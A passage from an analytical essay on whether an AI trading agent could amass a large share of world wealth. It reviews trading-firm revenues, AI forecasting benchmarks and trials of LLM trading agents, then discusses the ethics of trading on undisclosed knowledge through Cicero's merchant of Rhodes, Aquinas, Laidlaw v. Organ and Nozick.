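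Suppose an agent captured this whole sum every year, at no cost, and earned the same return as everyone else on its earlier winnings. If the sum grew in step with the world's wealth, the agent would need about 14 years to reach 1% of that wealth and about 138 years to reach 10%. An agent growing at 44% a year would need the entire $375 billion to keep up that rate once it had about $850 billion of capital, or 0.16% of the world's wealth. The agent that made 2% a day would need more than seven times that sum in its third year.

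But the pool is growing quickly. Revenue at the non-bank firms rose by 45% in 2025, and 2026 has been even stronger. Jane Street alone made $16.1 billion in the first quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. Its competitor Hudson River Trading more than quadrupled its second-quarter revenue from a year earlier.

| Firm | Period in 2026 | Trading revenue | Net profit |
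|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | January to March | $16.1 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | April to June | $11.4 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Citadel Securities | April to June | $7.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase (markets business) | April to June | $12.1 billion | not separately reported |

The second-quarter figures come from two Hedgeweek articles, *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* and *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*, and, for the bank, from Quartz (2026). Most of the trading firms' numbers originally came from unnamed people who had seen the results. Unusually large price swings helped these firms, and were linked partly to the war in Iran and partly to AI shares. Crisil Coalition Greenwich said it was unclear whether such revenues would last. Even if the total doubled, it would be less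 than 0.15% of the world's wealth.

### Why the total overstates forecasting profit

A market maker who buys a share at $99.99 and sells it a minute later at $100.01 earns two cents without predicting anything. The seller and the buyer both paid a little to trade immediately. Banks similarly earn much of their trading revenue by arranging and carrying out complicated trades for clients. An agent could compete for this business, but better forecasts alone would not win it clients.

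Revenue from forecasting is hard to separate completely from revenue from service. A market maker that predicts prices badly will lose money to better-informed traders, as dealers in Kyle's model would if they ignored the orders they received. Some market-making revenue is therefore a reward for good short-term forecasts. Crisil Coalition Greenwich counted $30.2 billion of the non-bank revenue as market making and $84.3 billion as trading and investment with the firms' own money. The second figure, only about 0.016% of the world's wealth, is closer to forecasting profit, but it also includes gains the firms made because the assets they held rose with the market.

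Trading revenue also overstates profit. Citadel Securities made $12.2 billion in trading revenue in 2025 but only about $6.5 billion in earnings before interest, taxes and some accounting charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). An AI agent might save on salaries, but it would still need computers and data. Hudson River's head of AI expects the firm's computing capacity to increase dramatically in 2027, so the agent's rivals are already spending heavily on the same things.

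### Jane Street's stake in Anthropic

The $375 billion isn't a strict upper limit on what an agent could earn. It appears to leave out hedge funds such as Medallion. A much better forecaster might also profit from pricing mistakes that all the existing firms have missed. The larger gap is that the figure excludes most of the world's investment gains, which go to people who hold assets for years and hardly trade.

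Jane Street was an early investor in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. In the third quarter of 2025, its holdings in private companies and funds added about $830 million to its trading revenue, mostly from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). The stake has probably brought much larger gains since. In November 2026, Anthropic set a price range for its first public sale of shares that valued the company at up to about $1.4 trillion, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reported. The prospectus does not name investors with less than 5%, so it gives no figure for Jane Street.

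The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, another early investor, reportedly put in about $1 billion from 2023 onwards and had a stake worth about $14 billion before the sale. Amazon, also an early investor, holds about 14.7%. At the top of the price range, that would be worth roughly $200 billion, more than half of what all the banks and trading firms made from trading in 2025.

Gains like these can be made without another trader losing money. An investor who buys new shares from a company gives it money to grow, and if the company succeeds, all its shareholders gain. The square-root law does not limit such a purchase in the same way, because the buyer and the company agree on one price for the whole block. But the company must be willing to sell, and it will usually offer only a small stake at a time. An agent that was very good at picking young companies would also have to wait years for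 the results.

Investments of this slower kind contributed to Jane Street's loss of about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade. The loss came partly from its stake in the hedge fund Situational Awareness and partly from bets on Asian shares. Even so, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) cites a person familiar with the firm's results who put its net trading revenue for the year to mid-August at more than $40 billion. A Jane Street partner wrote in a note to staff that its short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever".

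Outsiders cannot tell how much of that revenue came from forecasting. Regulatory filings show that Jane Street held $5.44 billion of shares in the chipmaker Nvidia at the end of September 2026, more than twice as much as three months earlier. *Jane Street more than doubled its Nvidia stake last quarter, filings reveal* (Chittum, 2026) explains that these filings leave out short positions and reveal little about how far Jane Street's options offset one another. The shares might have been a bet on Nvidia or a hedge for other positions that made money when Nvidia fell.

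## AI agents that trade: results of 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast world events about as well as skilled people. But most AI trading agents in public trials lost money or earned no more than their market exposure alone would have earned. Skilled forecasting does not guarantee trading profits, because market prices already reflect many people's forecasts.

Nearly all of these systems use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs learn from vast amounts of text, so they can read the news much as a human forecaster does, but faster and from more sources.

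### Level with skilled forecasters

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench uses this score to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points, about a year of LLM progress, and projected that LLMs would match them in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable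 from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing human forecasts from a single round in 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. The institute had acknowledged this weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

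In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included one about the price of Brent crude oil and one about a hantavirus outbreak. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The cup result does not show that they already have, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and the cup covers only about four months.

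### Beating a panel and beating a price

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs $0.60. A panel of experts puts the chance at 70%, and an AI agent puts it at 62%. The agent is far more accurate than the panel but has no edge over the market price. If it buys the contract, it pays $0.60 for something worth $0.60 on average and loses the trading costs.

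Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants see the platform's price from ten days before forecasts are due. An entrant can therefore do well by repeating that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post with published code, compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was reliably more accurate after correction for the number of tests. The due-date price is slightly more accurate than the older price entrants saw, but it is the right standard for a trader, who has to buy at the current price.

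Much of the models' apparent skill on these questions came from seeing the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

The two entries that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, with Brier scores 0.0220 and 0.0173 better than the price's. Each difference would count as significant if it were the only one tested. A little algebra shows how much such a lead would be worth. If an agent's probability p is correct and the price is m, the price's expected Brier score is worse than the agent's by

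[p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m²] − p(1 − p) = (p − m)².

An average advantage of 0.0220 therefore implies a typical gap of √0.0220, or about 15 cents on a $1 contract. An agent that could trade on that gap would have a very large edge. But of the four platforms that supply the questions, only Polymarket takes real-money bets, and people have less reason to correct a wrong price when no money is at stake.

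Some AI forecasters bet real money. FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, an American prediction market. Theo Summer, a co-founder of another forecasting company, Preseen, used AI tools to help him turn $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. His money grew by an average of more than 5% per calendar day, faster than the 2% a day that one online commenter had imagined for a superhuman trader. That rate is plausible, since a bettor who wins 60% of even-money bets and stakes the Kelly amount would need about 540 bets to achieve the same growth.

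However, this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI trader can expect. He also cannot keep up this rate for long, since another seven months of it would bring him about $107 billion. Annanay Kapila, a former quantitative trader who now runs an exchange, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* that prediction contracts are often thinly traded, which makes it hard to invest much money in them.

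FutureSearch has also claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one whose value does not depend on whether the market rises or falls. If this is true, nearly all of that return is alpha. The claim rests on the founder's word, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found it believable but allowed that the result could be luck.

### Contests at live prices

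The startup Nof1 ran four contests in its Alpha Arena, giving eight leading models $10,000 each per contest. The models traded American technology shares for two weeks, under instructions that ranged from playing safe to using high leverage. Business Standard reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their capital. The best result came from Grok 4.20, which made 158 trades in a contest where Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said the models tend to mistime trades, misjudge how much to stake and trade too often. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two.

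*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models simulated money and live prices for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Each model managed one portfolio of cash and shares in 15 large American companies, and another spread across ten Polymarket questions. All 21 made money on shares, gaining 1.8% to 6.3%, but 17 lost money on Polymarket, and some of those lost more than half of their portfolio there. GPT-4.1 gained the most on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket.

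To test whether the models were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each decision had taken effect several days late. The delay cost about 2% on Polymarket but almost nothing in shares. On Polymarket, the models were therefore responding to news, though mostly not well enough to profit. The small effect in shares suggests that the models gained there mainly because they owned shares while prices were rising.

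*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the largest trials, which took place on two cryptocurrency platforms from the same laboratory. On the first, users put their own money into 3,505 accounts, and an LLM traded 12 memecoins in each account for 21 days. Memecoins are cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. The platform charged 2.3% per trade and periodically eliminated the weakest coin, so even a fairly good forecaster might have lost money. Many agents also made the same trades at the same time. On one day, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour.

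The second fleet, which traded from June to August 2026, paid much lower fees. Most of its agents had simulated money and traded contracts that follow the price of an asset. Over four days in August, 41% of the fleet's completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. The fleet had lost $217,000 by late July and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. These figures probably overstate the agents' performance, because the simulation ignored the effect of their trades on prices.

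The second fleet also sized its bets badly. Its median leverage was five times the capital at stake in both calm and volatile markets, although prices swung 5.7 times as much in the most volatile sixth of trades as in the calmest sixth. With the same expected return, the Kelly bet in the most volatile markets would have been about 1/32 as large as in the calmest.

### Yesterday's trades on today's news

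Live trials are slow and impossible to repeat. Researchers can replay old markets as often as they like, but information from later dates may leak into the test. This look-ahead bias can make a worthless trading rule seem very profitable.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports better-than-expected results or a raised forecast, and sells it short after the opposite. Many researchers match headlines to prices by date. A headline published five minutes after the market closes at 4 p.m. is then paired with that day's closing price, so the simulated trader buys at a price from before the news.

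On data from 2026, the rule tested this way earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent). An agent that put all its money into one such trade every day would more than double it in a year. Wang then reran the test using the minute each headline was published and let the rule trade only from the next opening price. The rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade, at which rate the same agent would lose about 15% a year. Nearly all the difference came from trades on 178 headlines published after the close, which earned an average of 103 basis points in the faulty test and lost an average of 8.3 in the corrected one.

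Wang built a benchmark called rta-bench-1 to prevent such errors. It replays the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of January to November 2026. Every fifth trading day, after the close, the agent sees prices, recent headlines and its own portfolio, and chooses among 56 large American stocks and cash. It trades at the next opening price, with costs that include price impact. Wang checks each run for leaks by replacing all prices and headlines after a given date with random ones. If this changes anything the agent saw before that date, the run has leaked future data.

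Six models from four companies completed 91 runs. Some runs used real names and dates, and others used only codes. The table compares the average returns of three of the models in the coded runs with those of simpler ways of investing.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
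| Trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |
| S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | 40.1% | −12.4% | 11.4% |

The trend-following rule, which makes no forecasts, beat every model in 2020 and 2026. Both the rule and the models benefited somewhat from hindsight, because Wang chose today's largest companies, which had done well.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha after Wang subtracted the returns from the overall market and three common investing styles. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same industry on the same day. An agent without skill should on average beat 50% of these random versions, and the models beat 54%.

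The models favored shares with good news, but their returns hardly changed when Wang removed the headlines or gave each share another company's headlines. Prices moved by about 0.4% within an hour of a headline about profits, and Wang found no reliable gain from buying after that. This is roughly what Grossman and Stiglitz would predict for news that thousands of people read at once. To profit, an agent needs to understand something in the headline that other readers miss, or to have other information.

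### Memory, market exposure and short tests

An LLM tested on past markets may also have learned from its training text what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved in various periods of 2022, without showing it any data. Its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training ended. But this knowledge did not help it trade. Models that saw the shares' real names mostly held more shares, and the names did not improve Luna's forecasts. Another model might make better use of what it remembers, so profits in a simulation of years before a model's training ended are weak evidence of skill.

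Agents can also look skilled because of how much of their money they hold in shares. In 2022, all six models in Wang's test lost less than the S&P 500, but they had on average kept more than half of their money in cash. In 2020, they timed the market badly, holding 69% of their money in shares at its peak and 14% at its lowest point. All the gains on shares in LiveTradeBench may have a similar explanation, since nearly any mix of shares would have made money in that period.

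In a short test, luck can easily hide skill or be mistaken for it. Wang repeated runs with the same model and market, changing only the random codes for the shares, and the results of any two runs differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

If an agent's alpha has a Sharpe ratio of S, then after T years its average return is about S√T standard errors above zero. Researchers usually ask for at least 2, so a test needs to last about 4/S² years. A Sharpe ratio of 0.81, which would be enough to outgrow the rest of the world by 0.30 a year under Thorp's assumptions, would take about six years to detect. Medallion's estimated ratio of 2.7 would take about seven months. Alpha Arena's two weeks were too short to detect either reliably, so its results are better evidence of reckless trading than of bad forecasting.

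*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 papers on LLM trading and found that none fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of shares, trading costs or the temptation to report only the best version of an agent. For example, one team tried several attitudes to risk and kept the one that earned the most during the test itself. Of ten papers that used real prices and gave full dates, there were eight in which the longest continuous test was shorter than a year.

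### Results above the market

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated brokerage account gained 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. LLMs were meant to read the news and advise on what to buy, but during this period fixed formulas supplied the advice, so no LLM directed the trading. The account mainly bought ten stocks that had risen strongly over the previous one to three months.

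It also took much more risk than the index. At one point, the account was 26.8% below its peak, compared with 6.3% for the index fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower. Jia and colleagues later replayed the period with and without LLM advice. All three versions of the system gained between 55.5% and 58.7%, so the advice made little difference. These replays have timing problems of their own, and the replay of the original system earned about 26 percentage points more than the real account. The account is evidence that buying recent winners worked in one rising market, but it provides almost no evidence about AI forecasting.

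*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) let LLMs make trading decisions at live prices for two months. The best Tesla trader had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the shares, but it earned 40.8% while holding earned 46.9%. A Sharpe ratio from two months of daily prices has a standard error of about 2.5, so the difference in Sharpe ratios means very little. Another agent did much better than the market on bitcoin, but the study tested four designs with several models on four assets, and with that many combinations a few will probably look excellent by luck.

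The successes of private investors are even harder to judge. Jake Nesler, a software engineer, told the Los Angeles Times that his agent had earned about 7% in 30 days of trading with simulated money, while the S&P 500 gained 4.5%. The account had fallen by as much as 22% along the way. Nesler said anyone could do as well with "dumb luck on options".

### What the trials leave out

The failures in these tests leave open whether an AI agent can beat the market. Wang used small and mid-sized models, which gave one answer per decision and could not search for information or use other tools. The models saw only public prices and headlines about the largest American companies, which many professionals already study. The prices of smaller companies may react more slowly to news. None of these trading trials included the strongest AI systems of late 2026.

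The people with the best trading agents have the least reason to enter a public contest. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that the public would not hear about successful LLM strategies for some time. He added that models cannot learn the practical methods of secretive trading firms from public text. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a leading hedge fund, where they would have private research and cheaper trading.

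These are good reasons to be cautious, but they are not evidence that some undisclosed agent has a large edge. Private data and cheap trading already help human-run funds, so an agent that succeeded with them might do so largely because of the fund's advantages. The trials are evidence against the more modest claim that an ordinary LLM with a news feed can beat the market. Wang's 91 runs make that unlikely for large American shares.

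### How funds use AI agents

Professional investors use LLMs widely for research but have so far given them very little money to trade. According to Business Standard, quantitative funds use LLMs to read news, hedge funds use them to draft memos, and companies from JPMorgan Chase to Balyasny Asset Management use them in nearly every part of their business except trading. A person usually still approves any trade with real money.

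Some funds buy AI forecasts from other companies. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, and a founder of the British company Mantic says some of its customers use its forecasts when they trade. Intelligent Alpha uses LLMs to run a fund and tests how well they predict company profits. In late 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. Share prices may already reflect most of what makes those changes predictable, so trades based on the predictions may not reach the same success rate, which would be remarkable for trading.

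Wang found that agents follow rules much better than they pick shares. When GPT-5.6 Luna was told to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its holdings of shares fell by 30 percentage points on average, but its choice of shares did not improve. This suggests that a fund with its own edge could use an agent to carry out its strategy cheaply.

Private investors have adopted trading agents faster. Robinhood and Webull now let customers connect AI agents that trade on their own, and the American head of Moomoo, another brokerage, estimates that agents could make up about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026. The Wall Street Journal article that reports this, republished by Hindustan Times, also cites a working paper in which AI models recommended a narrow range of expensive, much-discussed shares and did no better than passive investments. If many small investors let similar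 agents decide for them, a better forecaster may find their mistakes easier to predict.

### How long a lead would last

A forecasting lead is worth most if rivals cannot soon match it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated in late 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. The Metaculus Cup winner also suggests that rivals can catch up quickly. Jeffrey Liang built it in less than 150 hours, spending a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

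The next table shows what an agent could do with a lead of a given length. The middle column assumes that the agent's wealth grows 0.30 a year faster than everyone else's until the lead ends. The last column gives the return per trading day the agent would need to turn $10 million into 1% of the world's wealth in that time.

| Length of lead | Gain relative to everyone else | Return needed per trading day for a 1% share |
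|---|---|---|
| Six months | 16% | 11% |
| One year | 35% | 5.4% |
| Two years | 82% | 2.7% |

An agent with a single lead of six months would therefore need a log growth rate about 40% higher than that of Summer's Kalshi account, and to sustain that rate while trading trillions of dollars. Even if it started with $10 billion, about as much as Medallion manages, it would need to grow by about 5% per trading day.

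Rivals may not need to buy access to a leading company's model, because they can download open-weight models, which anyone can run. In LiveTradeBench, the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B gained 5.2% on shares and 1.6% on Polymarket. OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a year later, gained 5.3% on shares and lost 24% on Polymarket. Neither model showed a real edge, so these results don't prove that open models have caught up. But an estimate of how many months open models trail on general tests may be a poor guide to trading, because LiveTradeBench found almost no correlation between a model's general ranking and its return on shares.

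The calculation is too pessimistic if the same owner keeps getting better models first. An AI company could trade with each new model before selling access to it, then switch to a newer one before rivals caught up. Even if it were only six months ahead at any moment, it could keep its edge for years. It would have to delay or give up some sales, and customers trading with its older models would still correct many of the mispricings it hoped to exploit. Private data could also extend a lead, because a rival with the same model would not have that data.

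A faster rival can also take away an agent's advantage, even with a worse model. If an agent profits by understanding a company's accounts better than anyone else, a slightly worse model that spots the same mistake an hour earlier will take most of the profit. Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for people without expensive tools. AI traders in those markets would then mostly trade against each other.

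## The merchant of Rhodes and Laidlaw v. Organ: is the profit honest?

An agent that beats the market often profits from people who would refuse its price if they knew what it knows. This is honest in the narrow sense used so far, provided the agent stays silent without deceiving them. Philosophers and judges have long disagreed about whether that is enough, and about whether a fortune built from acceptable trades must itself be acceptable.

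### Silence at Rhodes

Cicero discussed the best-known case in 44 BC, in the third book of *De Officiis* ("On Duties"). Rhodes is short of food, and grain is extremely expensive. An honest merchant arrives from Alexandria with a full cargo of grain. On the way he saw other ships bringing grain to Rhodes, but the Rhodians don't know they are coming. Should he tell the Rhodians, or keep quiet and sell at the highest price he can get?

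Cicero attributes the opposing answers to two Stoic philosophers, Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. According to Diogenes, a seller must declare any defects the law requires him to and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can. Antipater replies that people have a natural duty to serve one another, so the merchant may not hide from hungry people that relief is close. Diogenes answers that not telling is different from concealing. He says he is not concealing the nature of the gods from Antipater by failing to explain it, although that would be more useful to know than the price of wheat. He adds that if fellowship obliged people to give away everything that might help others, nobody could sell anything.

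Cicero sided with Antipater. He accepted that silence alone is not concealment, but he thought a person conceals something when, for his own profit, he tries to keep others from learning what it is in their interest to know. He called such a person sly, cunning and anything but honest, though he admitted that Roman civil law could not cover every such silence. An agent that hid its forecasts and split its orders to avoid notice would fail Cicero's test on nearly every trade, though it would easily pass Diogenes's.

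In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave a different answer in his *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent's English version, *Question 77. Cheating, which is committed in buying and selling*). He thought the merchant would be very virtuous to tell the buyers about the coming ships but did not owe it to them. The ships will make the wheat cheaper later, but he is selling it at the price people offer today. The merchant would have to disclose a hidden defect, because it makes the goods worth less now. The same rule applies to buyers, so someone who knowingly buys gold from a seller who thinks it is copper must make restitution.

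This distinction divides an agent's trades awkwardly. An agent that buys wheat because it expects a drought resembles the merchant, but one that buys shares because it has worked out from the accounts that the company is already worth twice its price seems closer to the person who buys gold sold as copper. Aquinas might still excuse the share purchase, since anybody can read published accounts and he did not require anyone to point out a plain defect, such as a horse's missing eye. That excuse is weaker if only a machine could have worked out the company's value from the accounts.

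Theologians' arguments about the merchant of Rhodes shaped later legal debates over what a seller must disclose, according to research by Martin Josef Schermaier that Decock cites.

### Tobacco in New Orleans

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), it was the buyer who kept quiet. On the evening of Saturday, 18 February 1815, when people in New Orleans still believed that Britain and the United States were at war, Hector Organ was bargaining for 111 large barrels of tobacco with Francis Girault, a partner in Peter Laidlaw & Co. That night, three men brought news from the British fleet that the two countries had signed a peace treaty at Ghent. One of the men had a brother with a one-third share in the profits of Organ's purchase, and the brother told Organ the news on Sunday morning.

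Organ called on Girault soon after sunrise. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price of tobacco. According to the sellers' lawyer, Organ did not reply, and Girault sold him the tobacco anyway. A handbill announced the peace at 8 o'clock, and Organ received his bill of sale between 8 and 9. The news raised the value of the tobacco by 30% to 50%, a gain of about $2,300 to $3,800 on a purchase of $7,544.69. Organ said the firm took the tobacco back by force the next day. He sued, and the trial judge told the jury to find for him.

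Before the Supreme Court, the sellers' lawyer, Charles Ingersoll, argued that silence in reply to such a question was as deceptive as a false answer. Organ's lawyer, Francis Scott Key, replied that Girault could have insisted on an answer and that silence might as easily have meant yes as no. He called the sellers' idea of fairness a "romantic equality", because two parties never know exactly the same facts or draw the same inferences. His point about inferences applies particularly to AI agents, which may read what everyone else reads and understand more of it.

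Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ did not have to volunteer the news. He wrote that it would be hard to set proper limits to a duty to disclose "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But neither party may "say or do anything tending to impose upon the other", and Marshall thought a jury should have considered whether Organ had done so. The court therefore reversed the judgment Organ had won and ordered a new trial.

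Marshall did not say whether silence after a direct question can mislead. He also did not explain how a messenger's news was equally accessible to Girault, who could have learned it before 8 o'clock only by luck or through better connections. Later lawyers have not fully settled when silence is a wrong. Klass (2025) argues in *Disclosure* that a party's failure to speak is best understood as one consideration of fairness when the other party was mistaken, not as a separate ground for escaping a contract. In share markets, the modern law of inside information adds stricter duties for certain people.

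### Why the law might protect a secret

Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, argued on economic grounds that the law tends to let people keep quiet about what they have learned through a deliberate and costly search, but tends not to protect what they have learned by chance. Suppose a mining company spends $100,000 surveying each of ten farms and finds ore worth $3 million under one of them. If it has to tell the farmer before making an offer, he will ask for nearly $3 million, and the company will lose most of the $1 million it spent. Companies would then stop surveying, and the ore would stay in the ground. Someone who hears about the ore by accident doesn't need the profit as an incentive to search.

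This argument fits Organ badly, because he got his news from an associate's brother and not from research. It fits an agent's forecasts much better, but it supports only a reward large enough to pay for the search, including the searches that find nothing and the cost of building the agent. If a forecast costs $1,000 in all and earns $1 million, most of the profit was not needed to get the forecast made.

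A right to stay silent may also be worth little if the other party can ask questions. Every farmer could ask whether there was ore under his land, and a company that answered truthfully would lose its advantage. The law professor Saul Levmore therefore suggested that the law might sometimes have to tolerate a lie, which he called "optimal dishonesty". Borden examines this proposal in *Mistake and disclosure in a model of two-sided informational inputs*, using a model where sellers also gather information, so a rule's effect on their efforts matters too. An honest agent could not lie even if the law allowed it, but it could refuse to answer all such questions, even when it had nothing to hide, so that a refusal revealed nothing. It would not need to do this on an anonymous exchange, where nobody would ask.

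### Knowing something first

In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between discovering something people might never have known and learning early what everyone will soon know. He argued that trading on advance knowledge can enrich the trader without adding to output. The reporter's footnote to Laidlaw v. Organ translates an example by the French jurist Robert Pothier, in which the merchant of Rhodes sells grain at 100 livres a cask although it will be worth 20 in two days. The merchant gains 80 livres per cask at the buyer's expense, and the amount of grain does not change. If rival merchants each spend 30 livres per cask on lookouts and faster ships to get the news first, they use up real resources to decide who gets the 80.

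Deliberate effort alone therefore doesn't show that information deserves protection. *Mistake in Contract* combines Kronman's distinction with one between productive information, which helps people create wealth, and redistributive information, which only moves it. On that view, the law should protect productive information that someone acquired deliberately. The results of the ore survey qualify, but news of a treaty probably does not, even if a trader worked to hear it first.

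Defenders of informed trading reply that it makes prices more accurate, and that other people use prices to make decisions. If an agent foresees a poor harvest six months ahead and buys wheat for later delivery, the price rises, so merchants store more grain and farmers elsewhere plant more. The agent has then earned its profit by helping to make more food available when the shortage comes. In a modern market, the merchant of Rhodes could have sold grain for delivery the following week, and the price for that delivery would have fallen, revealing to the Rhodians much of what he was keeping from them. Because he sold privately and kept silent, they were left to ration their food and pay famine prices when relief was two days away.

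The reply is much weaker when the advantage lasts only minutes. In New Orleans, the handbill appeared perhaps an hour after Organ's visit. Hardly any planter or shipowner could have made a better decision in that hour, and because Organ bought privately, the market price of tobacco probably did not move until the handbill came out. If he had learned of the treaty weeks earlier and traded openly, he might have made the same profit per barrel while giving planters and shipowners useful warning. The trader's profit depends mainly on how far the price will move, while other people benefit more the earlier it moves, provided they can act on it.

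Fast traders may also make it cheaper for other people to buy and sell at short notice, and some of their profits may pay for slower research. These benefits could justify some fast trading, but they don't show that being a few seconds faster is worth what traders spend on it. Hirshleifer's objection applies more strongly to a fund like Medallion, which holds positions briefly, than to an investor who correctly picks young companies and funds their growth. Investors can also put more capital behind slow forecasts, so the profits that could grow largest are also the easiest to defend individually.

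### From one trade to a fortune

Pothier's example also recalls Joseph, whom nobody accused of injustice for buying up a fifth of Egypt's grain without warning the Egyptians of the coming famine. In Genesis, once the famine begins, Joseph sells the grain back to the hungry Egyptians, first for their money, then for their livestock, and finally for their land and their freedom, until Pharaoh owns nearly everything. Joseph tells no lies, and the Egyptians themselves propose the last exchange. But they trade to avoid starving, so their consent is hardly free.

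In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that a fortune of any size can be just. He asks the reader to start from whatever distribution of wealth seems fair, such as an equal one. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people pay to watch him, and he ends the season with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Everyone was entitled to the money they spent, and they chose to spend it this way. Nozick concludes that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is just. To keep wealth equal, the state would have to continually forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

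An agent's trades only partly resemble the sale of Chamberlain's tickets. His fans knew what they were paying for and would presumably have paid again after the game, whereas Girault would not have sold at that price an hour later. People who trade with the agent because they need cash or want insurance are like the fans, but those who trade because their forecasts are worse lose money they did not mean to give up. Nozick rules out force, theft and fraud, so his argument covers these losses only if Diogenes was right that silence is not fraud.

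Nozick also limited how much a person may acquire. John Locke had written that people may take unowned things if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick's version, which he called the Lockean proviso, forbids taking so much of something that others end up worse off than if nobody could own it. Under this rule, nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The limit also applies to purchases, so nobody may buy all the drinkable water in the world, even from willing sellers.

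This could stop an agent that bought up something people cannot live without, but it is a very low standard. An agent that owned half the world's wealth would pass if other people still lived better than they would in a world without private property. Nozick also argued that a researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials deprives nobody by keeping it, since others can still use the materials. He could say the same about a forecast made from public data.

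### What the buyers did not agree to

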